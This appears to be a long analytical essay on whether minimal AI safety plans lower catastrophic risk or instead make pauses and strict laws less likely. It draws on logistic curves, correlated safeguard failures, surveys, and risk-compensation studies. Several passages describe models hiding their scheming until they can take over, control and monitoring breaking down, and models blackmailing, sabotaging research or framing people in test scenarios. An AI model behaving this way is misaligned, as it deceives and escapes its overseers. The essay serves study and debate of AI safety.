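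Another commenter asked for specifics that the paper leaves out: how likely amplified oversight is to fail, what Google DeepMind would do in that case, and whether it would then be too late for the world to pause. Shah replied that people outside this debate don't expect plans to include such estimates. He doubted, for example, that the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, had a long section on what would happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. The commenter checked and found that it didn't, but argued that everyone at the time could see that failure would mean a return to the nuclear arms race. By contrast, nobody outside Google DeepMind knows what it would do if its main approach to alignment failed.

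Shah's scepticism and Karnofsky's experience are compatible, because they concern different kinds of work. Researchers who don't yet know which methods will succeed gain little from a detailed schedule, and may waste time following it. By the time Anthropic was installing its weapons filters, the remaining problem was mostly getting busy people in many departments to cooperate, and a written goal helped. A minimal plan is therefore more likely to change what a developer does when it covers work staff already know how to do, such as monitoring every internal agent, than when it requires a breakthrough in understanding how scheming arises.

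The commenter's request would be reasonable even if a roadmap didn't help Google DeepMind's researchers. A government deciding whether to let a company build superintelligence would need to know which results would make the company stop, and so would an employee deciding whether to stay. Publishing the answer helps them only if somebody reads it critically. Shah said that hardly anyone outside Google DeepMind seemed to care whether his paper was consistent or likely to work, apart from people who dismissed it without reading it.

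## Whether partial safety measures lower the risk

A plan may lead a developer to do something it would not otherwise have done and still make the world hardly any safer. On one view, every sensible measure removes some risk, so a developer that carries out half of a plan gets a good part of the benefit. On another, a developer's precautions do almost nothing until they pass a high threshold, which half of a plan would not reach.

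### Shah's objection to Hobbhahn

Hobbhahn originally claimed that leaving out any first-layer measure would very likely lead to catastrophe, which implies a threshold. Shah replied with the example of a developer that keeps its AI's reasoning readable and monitors both reasoning and actions, but skips the further safeguards Hobbhahn wanted as a second line of defence. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim meant that this developer was very likely heading for catastrophe. Shah found it hard to see how anyone could believe that without also expecting the complete plan to fail.

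Shah's point is good, because a backup is essential only if the main defence will probably fail. He thought that readable reasoning and monitoring would very likely stop the first AI that speeds up safety research from scheming successfully, though things could still go wrong later. He also thought a developer with weaker security than Hobbhahn wanted might get a good outcome, if only by luck. He did not object to the measures themselves, which could be worth taking simply because they reduce risk.

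Hobbhahn accepted this and replaced his forecast with a claim about acceptable risk. He now says that leaving out a measure would raise the risk clearly above the level he thinks humanity should accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this level is 5%, and that the risk is 30% with no plan, 12% with one measure missing and 4% with the full plan. The incomplete plan fails Hobbhahn's standard but still removes 18 of the 30 percentage points of risk. His revised claim therefore gives no reason to think an incomplete plan is useless.

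### The logistic curve

The logistic curve that Karnofsky used to explain his disagreement with Yudkowsky has a simple formula:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))*

Here x is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At x = 0 the odds are even, and each step of one multiplies them by about 2.7. The table shows what one step is worth at different points:

| Change in x | Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
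|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 to 0 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 1 to 2 | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

The disagreement is about where humanity is on the curve and how far a given measure would move it. The curve alone can't settle this, because every chance of success between 0% and 100% corresponds to some value of x. Someone who thinks x is now −5 could still be enthusiastic about a measure that raised it by five.

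Yudkowsky was using the curve by November 2017, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods by themselves. An investor asks a security expert to give the founder some tips, starting with easy ones, hoping to raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are a million to one, tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

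The expert places the startup so low because its founder pictures the system working but never failing, and nobody can add security to a system afterwards. An adviser who has to win an argument over every change can't make up for that. Shlegeris's ten people are in much the same position as the adviser, so anyone who finds the dialogue convincing will expect little from them.

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity's chances with AI in an essay urging people to help humanity "die with dignity". He was coy about whether he was joking, but many readers took the essay seriously. He thought humanity was so far down the curve that doubling its chance of survival would take it "from 0% to 0%", so he proposed scoring work by the logarithm of the odds. Each doubling of the odds then earns one bit of "dignity", however low they are. Even on this view a partial measure is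 better than none, and he thought accumulated bits might matter if some part of the problem turned out to be unexpectedly easy.

Nobody knows the value of x, and this uncertainty favours partial measures. Suppose someone is 90% sure that x is −5 but allows a 10% chance that it is −1. One step is then worth 3.3 percentage points on average, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the hopeful case, where x is −1. Yudkowsky warned against a careless version of this reasoning, in which people assume whatever would make their own scheme work. They tend to do this repeatedly, and after three assumptions with a one-in-ten chance each, they are planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Weighting the hopeful case by its probability, rather than assuming it is true, avoids this mistake.

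Karnofsky now rejects the curve as a description of the present situation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he denies that developers must either adopt dramatically better measures than anyone is on course to adopt or face almost certain disaster. He wants to "reduce risk on the margin" and to get as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He can still accept the formula, since he already thought we might well be on a steeper part of the curve.

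Some other researchers' estimates also put us on the steep part of the curve. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of takeover at 75% with almost no dedicated effort and 7% if international cooperation allows a decade of safety work. On the curve, that is a move from about −1.1 to 2.6. He recommended concentrating on two cases in between, where a leading company uses a lead of some months to work on safety, or a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. These are one person's guesses, but his advice makes little sense unless less ambitious plans can also help.

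### Whether safeguards fail together

Part of the disagreement comes from how measures combine. If five safeguards each have a 50% chance of working, and any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the risk is about 3%. But if all five have to work, the chance of success is about 3%. Improving one of those five to 90% then raises the chance of success to less than 6%, while improving all five raises it to 59%. When measures depend on each other, improving one can therefore do little to lower the risk until most of the others improve too.

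Some measures on Hobbhahn's list, such as monitoring and control, can compensate for each other, but others are each necessary. By his account, a developer that prevents scheming but lets a thief take its model has still failed. Whether an alarm lowers the risk also depends on how the developer responds. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagines researchers finding signs that a model might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, nobody knows how to build a model that won't deceive them, and the project continues because rivals are close behind.

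Safeguards meant to back each other up may share a weakness. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%, the same as with one technique.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as early deception or a sudden jump in capabilities. Three cheap techniques that train a model on feedback from people or other AIs had almost all the same weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised dangerously from its alignment training. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, but it would probably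 be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

Dung and Mai's analysis was theoretical and left out monitoring and other ways to contain a misaligned model. They consider those methods promising because they work so differently from the ones they analyzed. A list like Hobbhahn's, which mixes training, monitoring and security, should therefore have fewer shared failures than a list of training methods alone.

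In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By a breakdown he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. In that case, existing measures would only have delayed the failure. Every way of adjusting training might fail if capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, and monitoring might fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

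In the other 70–80% of cases, Christiano thinks existing methods could work in principle, but developers might still cause a takeover by applying them badly. He says they could significantly reduce the risk by pushing these methods much harder, so on his figures extra diligence has a good chance of helping. One commenter was unconvinced, saying that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates across companies' models despite large differences in their alignment work. This was an impression, not a careful measurement, but if it is right, the companies that did more alignment work have not yet gained much from it.

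### Early warnings and a single critical attempt

Partial measures are more useful if developers can learn from failures before one is fatal. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares such measures to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer that can't solve alignment might still build and test safeguards that catch a misaligned model in time to correct it.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, expects plenty of warning if alignment is failing. Models are becoming more capable gradually, and people keep deploying them in new settings, so he thinks the harm will grow from one generation of models to the next and become obvious well before anything could cause extinction. He doesn't assume that people will respond well to the warning.

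Barak was arguing against a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who see a sharp divide. Before it, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test a rocket's parts on the ground, but they can't reach in and adjust them after launch. Similarly, developers can practise on weaker models, but they can't reproduce a real opportunity for the AI to take over beforehand. If so, a method that worked on every earlier model might still fail its most important test, which happens only once.

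Greenblatt took a position between them. He thought researchers would probably be able to study scheming models in advance, but described a case in which this goes badly. In that case, models learn to hide their scheming long before they can take over, and are willing to wait for more capable successors to act. Researchers could then study only the models that failed to hide their scheming, which might be quite unlike the dangerous ones. If a training method seemed to stop the scheming, they couldn't tell whether it had worked or had taught the model to hide better. The steadily growing harm that Barak expects might not appear either. Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible.

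### What experiments on alignment training found

Researchers can test whether training against one kind of misbehaviour prevents others, though they can't test a takeover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

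They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader test of misbehaviour.

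This is encouraging for anyone who favours partial measures, since a small and fairly cheap dataset made a large difference beyond the situations it described. But the study also shows that a developer relying on the blackmail test would have greatly overestimated its progress. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

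Other training may not carry over at all. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs behaving well, and cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported a disappointing result from a similar idea. The researchers gave one model 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another the same number about AIs choosing badly, and a third neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code.

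The models differed as expected on questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on documents about AI behaviour scored about equally well, whichever kind of behaviour the documents described. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI used different documents from Anthropic and deliberately left out safety training, so the two results don't contradict each other. Given both results, though, a plan can't just recommend "train on good examples" and assume a benefit.

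Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. A measure can therefore be worth much more in one plan than in another, so adding up separate estimates for each measure gives only a rough idea of the whole plan's effect.

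None of these experiments tested models past the divide that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Kutasov and colleagues said in May that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, and that their tests couldn't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Developers are still getting the visible warnings that Barak expects, and can use them to check whether a fix for one failure also prevents the next.

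## Whether a minimal plan makes stronger action less likely

A safety plan could work as intended and still leave the world in more danger if it convinced people that they didn't need a pause or a strict law. Officials who see developers monitoring their models and letting in outside assessors may conclude that the companies are managing the problem. A pause might remove much more risk than a short list of safeguards, so making one even slightly less likely could matter.

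### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the chance of a pause without the plan, and *q* the amount by which the plan lowers that chance. Rb, Rm and Rp are the risks of catastrophe under the baseline, under the plan and under a pause. The baseline here is default practice. Without the plan, the overall risk is

*p × Rp + (1 − p) × Rb*

With the plan, a pause is less likely, but developers carry out the plan's measures if no pause happens:

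*(p − q) × Rp + (1 − p + q) × Rm*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the plan's net benefit:

*(1 − p)(Rb − Rm) − q(Rm − Rp)*

The first part is what the safeguards achieve in a world that was never going to pause. The second is what the world loses if the plan prevents a pause. The plan helps if

*q < (1 − p)(Rb − Rm) / (Rm − Rp)*

In these three invented cases, the plan leaves a risk of 20% and a pause would leave 10%.

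| Risk under the baseline | Chance of a pause without the plan | The plan does harm if it lowers that chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | more than 45 points (impossible) |
| 20.5% | 10% | more than 4.5 points |
| 23% | 50% | more than 15 points |

If the baseline risk is 25%, the plan removes five points of risk. The chance of a pause is only 10%, so the plan can't lower it by more than ten points. Even if that chance fell to zero, the overall risk would still fall by 3.5 points. If the baseline risk is 20.5%, developers were going to do nearly everything in the plan anyway. The plan then removes only half a point of risk, so halving the chance of a pause is enough to make it harmful. In the last case, the safeguards remove three points of risk but matter only half the time, and the plan could reduce a substantial chance of a pause.

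The charge is therefore strongest against plans that add little, and against any plan published when a pause is a real prospect. With the same 20% and 10%, a plan can't do net harm if it removes more than about half a point of risk when the chance of a pause is 5%, 2.5 points when it is 20%, or ten points when it is 50%. The AI Futures Project gives a deal like Plan A a 5–20% chance, so at present a plan with a few substantial additional measures would probably do no net harm. The same plan could do net harm after an election that made a pause likely.

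The formula also works for a strict law if Rp stands for the risk under that law. Suppose the law would leave a 15% risk and has a 40% chance of passing. A plan that cuts the risk from 21% to 20% does harm if it lowers the law's chances by more than 12 points. A law is easier to pass than a pause, so a plan can lower its chances by more, but each lost point adds less risk.

### Looking safe and being safe

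One critic of safety jobs at AI companies distinguishes how safe a company's systems are from how safe they look. AI companies need investors, customers and tolerant regulators, and would lose all three if their systems seemed dangerous. The critic also believes that nobody can make general-purpose models properly safe near their present scale. If so, safety staff mostly make the company look safer, and the public loses its reason to restrict the company. In the formula, Rb − Rm is then close to zero, so any fall in the chance of a pause makes their work harmful.

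A philosopher who debated this with the critic agreed that the conclusion follows from the premise, but doubted the premise. Control methods might work long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems. People who worry about catastrophe may also take warning signs more seriously when they work alongside the developers. The philosopher was sceptical that outsiders can tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, better work would barely change how safe the company looks. Good work can also make a company look worse, because careful measurements of what its models can do may alarm outsiders.

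That last point seems right, and it applies to much of what Hobbhahn recommends, since tests for scheming reveal bad news if there is any. The critic's case is stronger against measures that customers notice, such as filters, because these make a product seem well behaved without showing whether a more capable model would behave well.

Very few voters have read Hobbhahn's post, so it can hardly have reassured them. Company announcements reach many more people, but developers already advertise their safety work and would go on doing so without his list. Only the reassurance that a plan adds belongs in *q*, just as only the measures it adds belong in its benefits.

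A plan can also lend legitimacy by letting each company see itself as the responsible one. Karnofsky described how a careful company with a comfortable lead could use that lead to do safety research. A reader worried that every company might believe it was that company, and that none would know when to stop improving its models. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He thought people who constantly considered the risks should in theory be able to decide when to stop, but that in practice it would take a lot of preparation, including work on standards, to make a pause likely.

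### Removing a reason to wait

Safety work might also lead companies to deploy dangerous AI sooner. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI until someone has solved its legible problems, but they may deploy it despite more obscure ones. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

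On this view, the items on a minimal plan differ greatly in how they affect the chance of stronger action. Stopping thieves from taking model weights solves a problem that any executive understands. Research on how scheming arises could turn an obscure danger into one that leaders find hard to ignore.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Leaders do sometimes wait, but this year's training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted only weeks. If those are typical, solving a legible problem early brings deployment forward by weeks, which seems worth accepting for a safeguard that works. Dai's argument would be much stronger if an unsolved problem could hold up a company for years.

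Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly. The standard reply to such arguments, which the commenter didn't fully endorse, is that "good things are good". Someone answered that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is capable and safe. The slogan therefore can't settle the disagreement. Dai also reports a more specific objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning today's models, before they can make progress on a less legible one.

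A related argument is that safety research without regulation mostly slows down careful companies. Reckless companies skip the new safeguards that careful ones adopt, so they pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones. The person who made this argument thought its weakest step was perhaps the claim that safety work slows a company down. That claim is even weaker for a minimal plan, because most of the measures require few resources, although keeping reasoning readable may require more.

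### Whether protection makes people careless

Developers might also respond to the extra safety by taking more risks, which psychologists and economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards had achieved nothing overall, because drivers responded to them by driving more intensely. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about drugs that prevent HIV infection, later work has shown that his results were wrong.

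Research on face masks has found that people compensate by standing closer, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023), Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues had experimenters ask more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a mask. Pedestrians stood between one and four centimetres closer to a masked stranger. In a virtual reality test with 64 people, the distance shrank by 12–18%. The researchers found that a mask still lowered the risk of infection under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that it only halves that risk and that people stand 15 centimetres closer because of it.

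Results on face masks and bicycle helmets are less consistent. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) attached an eye tracker to either a helmet or a baseball cap. The people in helmets took more risks in a laboratory test, although the helmet couldn't protect them from anything. But in a review of the subject, 18 of the 23 articles found no support for the idea that helmet wearers take more risks.

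These studies are a reason to doubt that people always respond to safeguards by taking enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, because a pedestrian edges closer without much thought, whereas a company may install a monitor precisely so that its coding agents can work with less supervision. Managers under competitive pressure could deliberately use up most of a safeguard's benefit, which would raise Rm, the risk with the plan, even if the plan didn't affect the chance of a pause.

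It also matters who becomes less careful. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV, and researchers worried that circumcised men would take more sexual risks as a result. Trials found little or no sign of this, though the men had received intensive health education. The models described in *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* suggest that the benefit to the population would shrink only slightly if just circumcised men and their partners took more risks, but substantially if everyone did, including uncircumcised men.

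Rival developers correspond to the uncircumcised men. In the earlier example of five developers at 2% each, one company adopts a plan and cuts its own risk to 1%, which lowers the combined risk from 9.6% to 8.7%. If that company then moves faster and loses half of its improvement, the combined risk is still only 9.1%. But if the other four each let their risk rise by a quarter of a percentage point because the industry now seems to be behaving responsibly, the combined risk returns to about 9.6%.

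### How a plan could make stronger action more likely

A plan can also raise the chance of a pause or a law, in which case *q* is negative and this effect adds to the plan's direct benefit. A specific list shows what companies are leaving out. Wang and colleagues could mark companies down on the security of model weights only because the companies had promised to protect them. Legislators can borrow a plan's wording, as they did with voluntary frameworks. An industry will also find it harder to dismiss a proposed requirement as impossible if the measure already works at several companies.

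A minimal plan's most valuable contribution may be agreement on when to stop. Staff, rivals and officials can discuss calmly which test results would justify a halt before anyone has built a dangerous model, whereas afterwards the company that built it has a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's experience shows a limit to agreeing in advance, since its old thresholds gave staff a reason to conclude that the models hadn't reached them. Outside assessors would help if they judged the results themselves.

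All of these effects depend on how the plan is written. If it lists what a company should do but never mentions a halt, legislators who want to require one will find no text in it to use. The effects also depend on whether the plan's measures can produce evidence. Monitoring that catches a model sabotaging research might persuade a sceptical official more than any argument about future risk.

### Voluntary rules in other industries

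The most direct evidence for reassurance comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Either all companies or only half joined the programme, and they promised packaging with either 70% or 30% recycled content. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, especially when the whole industry took part.

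Malhotra (2019) later reported simulations in which the pro-regulation side dominated in 68% of cases without any voluntary programme. This fell to 16% when every company took modest steps and to 4% when every company took substantial steps. Getting every company to join therefore mattered much more than what they agreed to do.

If a minimal plan had a similar effect on the chance of a pause, it would be harmful in the case where that chance is 50%, because a fall of 52 points would eliminate it. But these results come from simulations of a political contest, based on experiments about environmental rules, and don't show that any legislature would have voted differently. People who fear for their lives may also be harder to placate than people concerned about plastic.

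The finding about breadth probably carries over to AI, which creates a problem for planners: a safeguard removes the most risk when every developer adopts it, but that is also when it should reassure people most. The worst case is a pledge that the whole industry signs but that requires almost nothing new. So far, AI developers have been too uneven to show the public a common commitment to safety, since several large ones have no safety framework.

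Economic theory suggests that voluntary rules can be harmful or useful even when companies adopt them to avoid government regulation. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay would do more harm in AI than in most industries if dangerous models are only a few years off. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, show how companies can prevent a law by doing enough that consumers no longer find it worth campaigning for one. They give conditions under which nobody ends up worse off. They also found that companies released less toxic waste where membership of conservation groups had grown, and they took that growth as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

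So the threat of a law can lead developers to adopt voluntary measures, and those measures can then weaken the threat. If developers adopt a plan mainly because they fear a law, campaigners who stop pushing for the law once the plan appears may lose the plan as well as the law. In another model in this literature, self-regulation improves welfare if the regulator's only alternative is a mandatory rule, but reduces it if the regulator settles for a voluntary agreement. The American government has lately preferred voluntary agreements with AI developers.

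The chemical industry shows how little a voluntary programme may achieve. After the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, the industry's trade association required its members to accept safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the programme had no effective outside inspection and no way to punish members that ignored the codes. A 1999 study found that participating companies had worse environmental performance than non-participants. Polluters may have had more reason to join, so this doesn't prove that joining made them worse. But a programme like this leaves Rb − Rm near zero, so even slight reassurance does net harm. The outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI improve on Responsible Care, but they also have no power to punish.

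Voluntary action by companies doesn't always reduce public support for legislation. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that corporate changes can raise it, depending on people's political orientation. Perhaps some people take a company's promise to change as an admission that something was wrong. The first state laws on frontier AI came after voluntary frameworks had spread, which is compatible with voluntary action raising support for legislation, but nobody knows whether stricter laws would have passed sooner without those frameworks.

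### When a small remedy competes with a large one

Experiments on climate policy have tested whether offering people an easy measure reduces their support for a painful one. When respondents could choose only between a carbon tax of $40 a ton and doing nothing, 70% chose the tax. When a second group could also choose to enrol households automatically in renewable energy plans, either instead of the tax or alongside it, only 55% supported the tax. A larger repeat of the experiment found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which could have been due to chance.

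When the experimenters described the carbon tax as more burdensome, offering the energy measure cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. Offering automatic enrolment in a pension plan instead made no difference, so respondents weren't just reluctant to approve two policies at once. The energy measure also reduced support among graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy. Of those asked about the carbon tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those asked about the energy measure first.

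Like the energy measure, a minimal AI plan is cheap, painless and aimed at the same problem as a costlier policy. But a 15-point fall in support doesn't mean a 15-point fall in the chance of a pause. The fall might make no difference if a president opposed a pause anyway, or it might decide the outcome if a vote was close.

Surveys about AI suggest that people accept only some substitutes for stronger action. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Support for banning local data centres also fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Each question allowed only one choice, so many people who picked standards might also have welcomed a ban.

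But the milder option in these questions was a law, and voters were much less keen on voluntary arrangements. They preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, a survey of more than 1,600 people, found that twice as many Americans trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic. A company's own plan may therefore do little to satisfy people who want a ban, while a moderate law might satisfy many of them. This is an inference, because none of the survey questions offered a voluntary plan as the only alternative to a ban.

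Good news about AI can still reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive messages lowered support. The messages were about energy and climate rather than catastrophe, but a developer's positive account of its safeguards might have a similar effect.

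The carbon tax experiments also point to a remedy. In the last one, 70% of respondents supported the tax when asked about it first, and 60% did when asked about the energy measure first. In a third group, which heard about the energy measure first but also learned how little it would reduce total emissions, 72% supported the tax. About four in five people supported the energy measure whether or not they knew its limits. If AI is similar, planners can keep support for their measures while saying how much risk would remain. Hobbhahn did some of this when he wrote that his suggestions were nowhere near sufficient, but a company that adopts them has less reason to say so.
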